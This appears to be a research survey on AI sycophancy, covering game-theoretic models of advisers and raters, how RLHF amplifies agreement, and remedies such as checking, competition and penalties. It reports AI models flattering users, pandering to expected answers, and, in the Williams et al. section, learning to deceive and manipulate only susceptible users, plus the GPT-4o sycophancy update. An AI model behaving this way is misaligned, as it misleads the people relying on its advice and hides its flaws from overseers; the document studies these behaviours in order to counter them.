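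Without commitment, the company could choose each answer separately, and if users believed every model to be honest and never checked, it would gain by making every answer as extreme as possible. Commitment to a known policy prevents this, because users would expect extreme answers from the weaker model and stop being impressed by them. As with other arguments from commitment, it is hard to see how ordinary users would learn the policy. The company also needs a different policy for each field, because the best distortion depends on how weak the model is there. Training would have to teach the model roughly how weak it is in tax law, for example, and how much to slant its answers as a result.

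This incentive to agree also requires that the user's view is visible to the AI system and is right on average. If she asks a neutral question, the company can't shade the answer towards her opinion, just as Prendergast's employee can't flatter a boss who keeps his estimate to himself. The company could still shade it towards what most users believe. A user who withholds her view also loses any improvement her knowledge would have made to the answer, unless she combines the two herself afterwards.

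Finally, Cheng and Reshidi assume that the company cares only about looking as reliable as it advertises. Evidence on whether sycophancy improves users' opinion of an assistant is mixed. In a user study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four AI personas, including a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Neither of these two was rated significantly better than the baseline assistant. However, the baseline was not neutral, since its feedback was particularly responsive to users saying they liked something. Ratings are also an imperfect test of this theory, in which sycophancy protects a model by preventing users from checking it, while agreement by itself makes the model look worse. A better test would measure whether users of a sycophantic assistant check less often and take longer to discover its weaknesses.

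### Checking as a remedy

Cheng and Reshidi conclude that checking can't make the model honest, because equal checking only replaces flattery with exaggeration. But if users check every answer, the exaggeration is small and they learn the truth each time, so it hardly matters to them.

Which answers people check matters as much as how many they check. In the example with sycophancy, randomly checking a quarter of all answers would remove the reward for agreement. This would take more effort than checking only surprising answers, since most answers are close to what the user expected, and the extra effort would go into checking answers she has no particular reason to doubt.

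One careful user can't bring about this change alone. The company sets its policy in training for all its users, so her checks protect her from individual errors but don't change the model's slant. An organisation that audits models could have more influence by testing a random sample of answers, including those that agree with the user, and publishing the error rate in each field. If users knew how reliable the model was in their own field, the company could no longer hide this by slanting its answers.

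## Theory: users who compare AI systems or limit their trust

A user who can't check an answer can put the same question to a second assistant and choose between the replies. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, by asking raters to choose between two answers and adjusting the model towards the chosen ones. Comparison can keep a well-informed assistant honest even if its only objective is to be chosen, and competition between assistants with opposing biases can give a user nearly the advice she would get from an unbiased one. Neither comparison nor competition does much about a bias that every assistant shares. A user with a single assistant of unknown quality has to protect herself instead by limiting how much its answers change her beliefs or how much it can influence.

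### Choosing between two answers

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who hears two speakers, one who knows the truth and one who knows nothing about the case. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the informed one, and at first she thinks each is equally likely to be informed. The speakers answer at the same time, and the judge compares their answers with rough evidence of her own, which they can't see.

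Suppose the owner of a new café asks two assistants how many customers she will have each day, and every number from 100 to 300 is equally likely. Her own estimate is within 50 of the truth, and every error in that range is equally likely. On Hörner and Onuchic's scale, where the state runs from −1 to 1, her estimate has a noise level of 0.5.

An answer is *consistent* with her estimate if it is no more than 50 away from it. If her estimate is 250, she can rule out any answer below 200 or above 300. The true number is always consistent, so if only one answer is consistent, she knows that it is correct and came from the informed assistant. If both answers are consistent, her estimate can't help her choose between them. Answers of 230 and 280, for example, fit an estimate of 250 equally well, because an error of 20 is as likely as an error of 30.

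### Why the tie-break matters

Suppose she tosses a coin whenever both answers pass. The uninformed assistant then does best to give the answer most likely to pass. An answer of 200 passes half the time, while 300 passes only a quarter of the time because few of her possible estimates are high enough, so the uninformed assistant would always say 200. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering to moderate answers. It can't be part of an equilibrium in which the informed assistant is honest, because the owner would learn that an answer of exactly 200 comes from the uninformed one.

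She can remove the incentive to pander by favouring the less expected answer when both pass. One rule that works, given by Hörner and Onuchic's formula, depends only on the answer further from 200. She chooses that answer 63 per cent of the time if it is 250, 76 per cent if it is 280 and 83 per cent if it is 300, and does the same for answers equally far below 200. If the uninformed assistant passes, she then chooses it 42 per cent of the time when it said 200 and 83 per cent when it said 300, averaged over the other assistant's possible answers. It passes half the time with 200 and a quarter of the time with 300, so its overall chance of being chosen is 0.208 with either answer (0.5 × 0.417 and 0.25 × 0.833).

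The uninformed assistant now has no reason to prefer any number, so it is willing to pick one at random, choosing each with the probability that it is the true one. If it does, two consistent answers are equally likely to be right, and the owner loses nothing by breaking ties in favour of the less expected one.

Exaggerating can lower the informed assistant's chance of winning, even though unexpected answers are rewarded, because an exaggerated claim may fail a test that the truth always passes. If the true number is 250, an honest answer wins 77 per cent of the time. A claim of 280 would fail the test 30 per cent of the time and win only about 67 per cent of the time, assuming the user tosses a coin when both answers fail.

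The owner learns the exact number with probability 0.583. In the remaining cases both answers pass and she chooses the wrong assistant half the time, so her overall probability of choosing wrongly is 0.208. Both probabilities depend heavily on how much she already knows.

| Her own estimate is within | Learns the exact number | Chooses the wrong assistant | Typical error before the answers | Typical error after |
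|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 14 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 25 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 41 | 26 |

A better-informed user is more likely to end up certain of the truth, but a less informed user's typical error falls more. The same pair of assistants can therefore widen or narrow the gap between users, depending on whether it is measured by certainty or by error. The owner also recognises unusual truths more easily, becoming certain three quarters of the time when the true number is 100 or 300 but half the time when it is 200. This is partly because the tie-break makes her reject the informed assistant 29 per cent of the time when the truth is 200 but only 4 per cent of the time when it is 300.

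Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement has an equilibrium in which the user identifies the informed assistant more often, even if she commits to a rule in advance or stages a more elaborate debate. Once the informed assistant is honest, she is right exactly when the uninformed one loses, and commitment has no value in a zero-sum contest. If her estimate is off by less than 25, letting the second assistant hear the first one's answer makes her strictly worse off.

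In the models of a single adviser, concern for reputation usually made full honesty impossible. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert, for example, is rewarded according to what the evaluator believes about her. Two equally credible answers must then earn the same reward, which has the same effect as choosing between them by tossing a coin. A judge who has to choose, however, can treat such answers differently.

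### When made-up answers become more agreeable

The uninformed assistant invents its answers, and in the café example these inventions are spread as widely as true answers. Hörner and Onuchic find three changes to the model that move the inventions closer to what the user already finds plausible. The informed assistant stays honest under all three changes.

If moderate true numbers are more common than extreme ones, the uninformed assistant stops giving extreme answers. Suppose the likelihood of each number falls in a straight line from a peak at 200 to zero at 100 and 300. Solving the paper's condition for this case shows that the uninformed assistant never answers below about 123 or above about 277. An answer outside that range therefore proves that its source is informed. The true number falls outside the range about 5 per cent of the time.

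A difference in reputation has a similar effect on the favoured assistant. If the owner starts out 60 per cent sure that the first assistant is the informed one, that assistant answers only between 133 and 267 when it is uninformed. The second assistant, when uninformed, still uses the whole range from 100 to 300. When both lack the relevant information, a well-known chatbot should therefore guess closer to the middle of the range than an obscure one. Researchers could test this by changing the name that users see above an answer.

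The third change replaces the pass-or-fail test with evidence that makes some answers more likely than others without ruling any out. The uninformed assistant then gives each answer some of the time, but gives moderate ones more often than they are true. The owner responds by leaning towards the more extreme answer, although she still picks the moderate one when her own evidence points to the middle.

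The honesty result also holds when the better-informed assistant can be wrong and the other has some information, as long as that information is a degraded copy of what the better-informed one has. The proof no longer applies if each has separate evidence about the truth. Two chatbots from different companies, trained on overlapping but different data, are probably closer to having separate evidence.

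### Do raters break ties this way?

Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to RLHF. The informed speaker becomes a *grounded* chatbot, which has the document, data or tool that a question requires, and the judge becomes a human rater. They conclude that having the rater choose between answers is enough to keep the grounded chatbot truthful, so all made-up answers come from the ungrounded one. The rater never has to reward an answer she finds less credible, because the preference for unexpected answers matters only when she is indifferent.

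That indifference is also a weakness, because a rater who gains nothing by breaking ties one way may break them another way. In the café example, breaking ties by tossing a coin would do little harm. The ungrounded chatbot would always say 200, the grounded one would still do best by telling the truth, and a rater who kept tossing coins would choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time instead of 21.

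A habit of favouring the more expected answer would do more damage. A truthful chatbot would lose every tie against a rival that always says 200. If it also said 200, the two answers would be identical and it would have an even chance of winning. It would therefore do better to say 200 whenever the true number was within 50 of 200, so the chatbot that knows the answer would pander too.

Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence suggesting that people lean in this more harmful direction. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that the preference data used in training favour answers that match users' beliefs, and Thaler (2024) found that people judge politically congenial news as more likely to come from a truthful source. In an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues (2023), many participants failed to pick out the expert when comparing expert and populist advice.

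In the version of the model with smoother evidence, a rational rater has a reason to favour unexpected answers, because ungrounded chatbots give the expected ones too often. But she would have to know that they do this. A developer could instead instruct raters to prefer the less expected of two plausible answers. This would be risky on topics where raters know too little to rule anything out, because the chance of failing the rater's test is what stops a chatbot from exaggerating.

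The model also departs from ordinary training in that exactly one of its two speakers is informed and neither can admit ignorance. In ordinary training, raters often compare two answers from the same chatbot, which may both be grounded or both be guesses. The ungrounded chatbot's best estimate is 200, which would typically be off by 58 customers. The random, spread-out answers that the tie-break encourages are typically off by 82. Hörner and Onuchic count answers near 200 as sycophantic because raters readily accept them, but the random answers are the ones that distort the chatbot's own best estimate.

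### Competition between assistants with different biases

Hörner and Onuchic's speakers don't care what the judge does after choosing. Collina and colleagues study companies that do care what the user does, whichever assistant advised her. Their central assumption is that a weighted average of the companies' payoffs, plus some constant, is within a small error ε of the user's own payoff for every action she could take and every state of the world. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In geometric terms, her interests lie in or near the *convex hull* of theirs.

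Suppose the café owner is choosing between a site on the high street and one by the station. Two companies share her interest in a successful café, but the first also earns a commission worth 0.2 if she picks the high street, and the second earns the same if she picks the station. Neither company's assistant is aligned with her. But the average of their payoffs is her own payoff plus 0.1 whichever site she picks, so subtracting 0.1 from the average gives her payoff with no error. If she can also decide not to open a café, which earns neither company a commission, no constant fits all three choices, and the best one leaves an error of 0.05.

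The main theorems guarantee that, in every equilibrium, the owner does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1. The proof considers one company switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned AI would follow. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching. If the owner would make the same decisions whichever company switched, the switch can't raise the weighted average of the companies' payoffs either. That average is within ε of her own payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch can raise her payoff by at most 2ε. Since the switch would give her at least what an aligned AI would, her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below that.

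In the example, if the first assistant keeps quiet about the station's advantages, the second company gains by having its assistant point them out. The outcome is also stable if both assistants tell the user everything, because neither can mislead her while the other is fully informative.

The argument depends on the owner making the same decisions whichever company switched. Collina and colleagues' three results ensure this in different ways. In the first, a perfectly aligned AI could tell her enough to identify her best action, so she would take that action no matter who informed her.

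The second result allows the aligned AI to give the user only approximate values for her actions, but restricts how she behaves. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good she currently expects each action to be. At the end she usually picks the action that looks best, but sometimes picks others, and she is less likely to pick an action the lower its expected value. The result also requires her information and the AI's to be substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

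The second result's guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. If she has two options, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to bound the error in her estimates at 0.1, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. Real conversations may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

In the third result, the user tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She would choose whichever company offered the aligned rule, so the condition holds automatically and the result needs no assumptions about who knows what. Of the three results, this is the closest to how a business buys software. It requires the user to measure how good her decisions are with each assistant, which a hospital could do in a trial but a person asking for occasional advice could not.

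### How often the user's interests lie within the mix

Collina and colleagues tested their central assumption on moral judgements and film ratings. For the moral judgements, the language model GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 scenarios in the role of an ordinary person with common sense, and its scores represented the user. Another model then reworded the prompt describing that role in 100 ways, and each rewording produced one imperfectly aligned AI. For the films, average human ratings represented the user, and 100 rewordings of a prompt about an average viewer produced the AIs.

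The best weighted average of the 100 AIs cut the mean squared error by about 52 per cent on moral judgements and 71 per cent on films, compared with the best single AI. Adding more AIs brought diminishing gains. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single AI, so the gain depends on choosing the weights well. The theorems hold even if the user doesn't know these weights, because they rely on competition between the AIs, but she couldn't get the same benefit by averaging several chatbots' answers herself.

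The pattern also held for variations on six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films, used in place of the rewordings. On real opinion polls, mixtures of nine language models' answers matched people's views better than any single model's answers did. In simulations of the third result, users did at least as well as the theorem predicts.

These tests measure average error, while the assumption as stated concerns the largest error over all actions and states. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof of the third result needs the assumption to hold only on average over the outcomes that could arise, which brings the tests closer to the theory. A greater concern is that the AIs in the tests differed because of random changes of wording, which scatter models around a target, while commercial pressure may push all of them in the same direction.

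### A bias that every assistant shares

A weighted average removes a bias only if some assistants have the opposite bias. If every assistant places between 0.1 and 0.3 of extra value on the user keeping her own view, any weighted average of them has at least 0.1 of that extra value, because weights can't be negative. Collina and colleagues suggest that training errors might cancel out across many models, provided each model's aims match the user's on average. If companies all trained on ratings from people who like agreement, their models' errors wouldn't average to zero. The experiments on moral judgements and films couldn't detect such a bias, because the models never saw the user's opinion before giving their own.

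The business-plan example shows how competition can fail to help the user. An assistant that praised every sound plan and three in seven unsound ones got her to invest twice as often as an honest one would, and its advice left her no better off than having none. Suppose two companies both follow this rule, and both earn a commission whenever she invests, whichever assistant she consulted. If one company made its assistant honest, she would switch to it and invest half as often, which would halve both companies' income. Neither company therefore changes, and she gains nothing from having a second assistant.

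Competition works much better if each company earns commission only from its own users. A company whose assistant was slightly more honest than its rival's would attract every user, so the rival would have to make its own assistant more honest still. This would continue until both were fully honest, much as two shops selling the same product undercut each other's prices. The result depends on users choosing the assistant whose advice serves them best. If they choose the one that praises them most, the same competition pushes both companies towards flattery.

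Whether competition can remedy sycophancy depends on what the companies compete for. Competition is promising against biases that differ between companies, such as favouring a sponsor's products. When assistants share a tendency to agree with the user, adding more of them helps only if at least one company has something to gain from offering an assistant that behaves differently.

### Limiting how far an answer can move her

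Some users have only one assistant and can't tell whether it is trustworthy. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser who reports his evidence truthfully with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. They look for the decision rule that gives the user the best guaranteed result, assuming that an untruthful adviser does as much harm as he can. The best rule always has a *trust region*. If the adviser's report would lead the user to a belief inside this region, she acts on that belief. If it would lead her to a belief outside the region, she acts as if it had moved her only to the boundary.

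Suppose a user starts out 50 per cent sure that her plan is sound. An assistant's evidence puts the probability at 0, 40, 60 or 100 per cent, each equally often. The assistant is truthful with probability 0.8, and she wants to minimise the expected squared difference between her final estimate and the assistant's true estimate. If she believes every report, this error could be as high as 0.136. Ignoring the assistant is slightly better, with an error of 0.130. Her best rule is to accept reports of 40 and 60 per cent but treat 0 as 27 per cent and 100 as 73 per cent, which guarantees an error of at most 0.093.

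Dworczak and Smolin also derive how likely the adviser must be to tell the truth for the user to benefit from consulting him. In this example, the probability must exceed one half. *Robust Trust* shows that the user gains nothing by committing to the rule before she hears the advice.

This user discounts extreme answers, while Hörner and Onuchic's user favours them, because the two are guarding against different advisers. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, an uninformed speaker who only wants to be chosen has reason to stay near the middle, so an unexpected answer that fits the user's own evidence counts in the speaker's favour. Here the concern is an adviser who wants to do harm, and who can do the most harm with an extreme report.

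A trust region limits the damage from a single large lie but does not correct small, regular slants. It therefore offers little protection against a sycophantic assistant, which is more like the first kind of adviser. If the assistant's evidence gives a plan a 40 per cent chance of success and it says 60 per cent to please the user, the report stays inside the region and she accepts it in full.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

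A user can also be cautious before she hears any advice. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision-maker, such as a hospital, that chooses which facts about patients to give an AI. The hospital knows what share of patients need treatment, but not how the facts relate to that need. The AI reports the relationship, and the hospital treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each patient it treats needlessly. The AI wants either to help or to do harm, but even a harmful AI's report must match the overall share that the hospital already knows.

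Suppose 30 per cent of patients need the treatment, and the hospital gives the AI a fact that separates 10 per cent of patients from the rest. At best, all of that 10 per cent need treatment and the AI reveals this, for an average gain of 0.1 across all patients. At worst, none of them do and the AI claims that they all do, for an average loss of 0.1. The AI can't get the hospital to treat the other 90 per cent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45 per cent of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30 per cent need it. The size of the group that the fact identifies therefore limits both the benefit and the harm.

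This protection weakens when the known share is closer to one half. Suppose 40 per cent need treatment and the hospital provides a fact that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The smaller group might be exactly the patients who need treatment. A harmful AI could then report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital would treat the larger group, where nobody needs it, and lose 0.6, while an honest report would have gained it 0.4.

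The hospital can limit the loss by choosing a fact that singles out just under 20 per cent of patients. To get the larger group treated, the AI would then have to claim that more than 40 per cent of all patients need treatment, which the records contradict. The hospital now gains about 0.2 at best and loses about 0.2 at worst. With these numbers, it should provide the more revealing fact if the probability that the AI is harmful is below one third, the more limited fact if the probability is between one third and one half, and nothing if it is higher. When only 30 per cent of patients need treatment, no intermediate choice is strictly best, and the hospital should switch directly from full trust to none when the probability that the AI is harmful reaches one half.

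When the hospital can also limit how informative the facts are, and at most a third of patients need treatment, the best compromise is to provide facts that could prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove that one doesn't.

Someone asking for advice on a business plan rarely has records like the hospital's, but a bank that reviews many plans does. If the bank knows that three in ten succeed, it can tell that something is wrong when an assistant calls six in ten sure successes. It would not notice an assistant that praised the right number of plans but picked the ones whose owners seemed most convinced.

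## Theory and simulation of training: how a model learns to agree

In an equilibrium, an assistant sends the message that best serves its goal, given how users will respond. A language model need not work this out, because its strategy results from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust it towards answers that earned a high reward. If the people who rate its answers slightly prefer agreement, training can turn that preference into a strong habit of agreeing. Raters with fixed tastes keep rewarding agreement however common it becomes. But a user who notices that the praise is uninformative stops acting on it, and a learning algorithm that faces such a user can become surprisingly informative.

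### From raters' choices to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between answers, and developers first train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The main early evidence that people's choices favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. They had a language model label about 15,000 pairs of answers by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. With the other features held equal, people were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But reinforcement learning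 can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because the models in the study were already sycophantic in some ways before it.

The *Bradley–Terry* model, a common way to turn choices into scores, assumes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. Suppose a café owner wrongly believes she doesn't need a food licence, and raters compare an answer that agrees with her with one that corrects her. If they choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

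### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training on such scores raises agreement. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between a high average score and staying close to the original model. A parameter β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. The best trade-off has an exact solution:

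new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model agrees with the café owner in 20 per cent of its answers. A score advantage of 0.405 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of β.

| Strength of training, β | Agreement if 60 per cent of choices favour agreeing | Agreement if 60 per cent of choices favour correcting |
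|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The raters' preferences determine whether training makes the model give the correction more or less often, and stronger training makes the change larger. In the middle column, raters prefer the correction 40% of the time, but a strongly trained model gives it only 6% of the time.

Real scores also vary among answers that agree and among answers that correct. Let p be the original share of agreeing answers, m₁ the average of e^(β × score) among them, and m₀ the same average among corrections. After training, the share of agreeing answers is p × m₁ / Z, where Z equals p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting p gives

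change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training therefore raises agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little to reinforce when the model almost never accepts the false claim. If the original model agreed with the owner in only 0.1 per cent of its answers, training would raise this to just 0.8 per cent at β = 5, but to 5.5 per cent at β = 10. Knowing the right answer therefore protects a model less as training gets stronger.

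When training is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score. Strong training gives more weight to the best answers, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. The average correction scores only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 20 to 23 per cent. At β = 2 it falls to 4 per cent, because training now strongly favours the corrections that score 3. A few exceptionally persuasive sycophantic answers could instead make strong training increase agreement.

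Shapira and colleagues then relate the average scores to the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak training reduces agreement.

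If the reward model fits the raters imperfectly, their preference for agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors. For example, if the model's predictions are wrong by 2 percentage points on average and all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, agreeing answers are guaranteed to score higher when the raters' average log-odds of preferring them are above 0.22. This corresponds to agreeing answers winning about 56 per cent of comparisons.

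Developers can't remove this bias by collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute. Raters may favour the answer that agrees with the user whichever side she takes, and training on balanced prompts would then teach the model to agree with everyone.

### How often scores favour agreement

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a test set built by Sharma and colleagues. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts and the correcting answers a higher average score on the majority.

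Next, a language model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best one. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where average scores favoured it and fell on the others. The theory predicts this, but a different result would have been surprising because reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. More independent evidence is that a model agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before. However, this comparison involves only one pair of models and covers all the prompts, including those where scores favour correction.

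The experiments start from existing reward models, so they don't test the step from raters' choices to scores. They also don't show why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters share the user's mistake and prefer the answer they believe. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it by having independent raters judge the same answers.

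### Penalising agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The right penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/β when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. In the café example it is 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and keeps agreement at 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the original, this penalty produces the one closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the original model had.

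They haven't tested the penalty themselves, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar measure of agreement when choosing the best of several answers. It is not yet known whether this smallest possible correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties do.

Developers would need to know during training which users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. They would also need a detector that reliably catches agreement, including when an assistant supports a false belief just by leaving out the facts against it. If the detector misses these omissions, a model trained against it could learn to agree that way.

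Another approach is to give some raters less weight. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) prove that when ratings favour the wrong action on average, an algorithm that learns to do well on the ratings keeps falling short of the true goal. If a wrong answer leaves the user 0.2 worse off than the right one, the loss approaches 0.2 per answer. More ratings don't help, and neither does siding with the majority, because the majority is wrong.

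Their algorithm occasionally compares ratings with something it can verify, such as a fact or a safety rule, and reduces each rater's weight according to the error. Suppose eight raters in ten are biased, so together they start with four times the weight of the truthful ones. If the biased raters' error is 0.5 larger on each check and the algorithm's learning rate is 0.1, their relative weight falls from 4 to below 0.05 after 88 checks. This works only if some raters are truthful. It can't correct a mild preference for agreement that all raters share, and a rater who is accurate about checkable facts may still reward flattery about a business plan.

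### Settling on agreement when raters prefer honesty

In the analysis of RLHF, agreement rises because it gets higher scores. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show that an agent with a wrong model of its raters can settle on agreement even when they approve of honesty more often than agreement. The agent repeatedly chooses between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting her, and a rater approves or disapproves. The agent assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ, which rules out raters who usually approve of both.

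Suppose raters approve of 70 per cent of agreeing answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. An agent that has always agreed sees 70 per cent approval, concludes that honesty would earn only 30 per cent, and continues to agree. One that has always been honest concludes that agreement would earn 20 per cent, and stays honest. For an agent that has done both, the value of θ that fits its experience best is

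θ = 0.7 × (share of answers that agreed) + 0.2 × (share that were honest)

This exceeds one half if more than 60 per cent of the agent's answers agreed, so its early habits determine what it does later. Xu and colleagues call a choice stable if it is the best one according to the belief that best fits the data the choice produces. Economists call this a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. Xu and colleagues prove the following pattern.

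| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent that assumes a single scale | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one half | Below one half | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below one half | Above one half | Is honest | Is honest |
| Above one half | Above one half | Can settle on either | Picks whichever earns more approval |
| Below one half | Below one half | Has no stable choice and can alternate | Picks whichever earns more approval |

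To rule out sycophancy, raters must therefore approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Approving of honesty more often than of agreement is not enough.

The trap can arise only when raters judge single answers, for example with a thumbs-up, because agreeing and honest answers can then both be popular. If every rating were instead a choice between one agreeing answer and one honest answer, the two approval rates would add up to 1. The agent's assumption would then be correct, and the agent would be honest whenever raters preferred honesty.

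Xu and colleagues tested the pattern on six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. They put a record of up to ten recent choices and rewards into the prompt, without training the models, and asked for the next choice. They repeated this for 50 steps at each of 100 combinations of approval rates. The models almost never chose agreement where the theory predicts honesty, and they switched most often where it predicts no stable choice. Where raters usually approved of both honesty and agreement, results varied widely between runs.

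Simpler explanations also fit the results. An agent that changed its answer after each disapproval would switch most often in the same region. An agent that had a correct model but never experimented could also get stuck on agreement, because it would never find out that honesty earns more. The results therefore don't establish that these models confuse agreement with honesty, and they provide little evidence about what happens when training changes a model's weights.

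Xu and colleagues recommend designing the beliefs an agent can form as well as its rewards. In the example, an agent that could estimate the two approval rates separately, and tried both answers often enough, would learn to be honest. The same ability would be harmful if raters preferred agreement, because an agent that understood them correctly would agree every time.

### Learning which users to flatter

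The solution for RLHF applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt contains clues about the user, training can raise agreement with users who reward it and lower it with everyone else.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive where this earned positive feedback. Even when no more than 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

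In communication-game terms, the models had learned to infer the user's type. If 98 per cent of users disliked manipulation, an assistant that couldn't tell users apart would have little reason to manipulate anyone. Similarly, a large enough majority of accuracy-seekers keeps an assistant honest with praise-seekers too. Clues in the conversation remove that protection by letting the assistant target only susceptible users. This also makes the problem hard to find, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with such users.

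Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering the training data with other language models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. Because the researchers built the susceptibility into their simulated users, the experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify susceptible users, but not how many real users are susceptible.

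### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained why in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

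Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification, as they point out. It also fits their conjecture about who does the rating, because people who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own prompts. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates the new reward, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

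It is even weaker evidence about the company's motives. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI cared about something besides immediate approval, but a company that cared only about its image would also have had reason to act after public criticism. OpenAI also had an interest in describing the outcome as a mistake. Its account does show one way a model can become more sycophantic without anyone intending it.

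### When the receiver learns too

The raters in these analyses have fixed tastes, but in a cheap-talk game the receiver's response to a message depends on how the sender has been using it. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated learning on both sides by having two simple reinforcement-learning algorithms play Crawford and Sobel's game, one as sender and one as receiver. Each algorithm estimated the reward from each of its options and gradually concentrated on the best ones. The basic version had six equally spaced states between 0 and 1, six messages and 11 actions, and they ran it 1,000 times at each level of bias.

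The algorithms nearly always reached an equilibrium, and they communicated whenever an informative equilibrium existed. With a bias between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. With a smaller bias, they fell further short of the most informative equilibrium. Full honesty is an equilibrium in this game for biases up to 0.1, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was almost zero. More experimentation during learning brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

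In one variation, low states were more common than high ones. The receiver then did worse, and the sender better, than under babbling, where the receiver ignores the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this. The result suggests that learning from its own payoffs does not always protect a receiver from manipulation.

### Why learning escapes babbling

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) mathematically analyse a learning sender whose receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. Babbling is an equilibrium of this game, but they show that when the two sides' interests coincide, a small chance deviation is enough to start the sender moving away from it.

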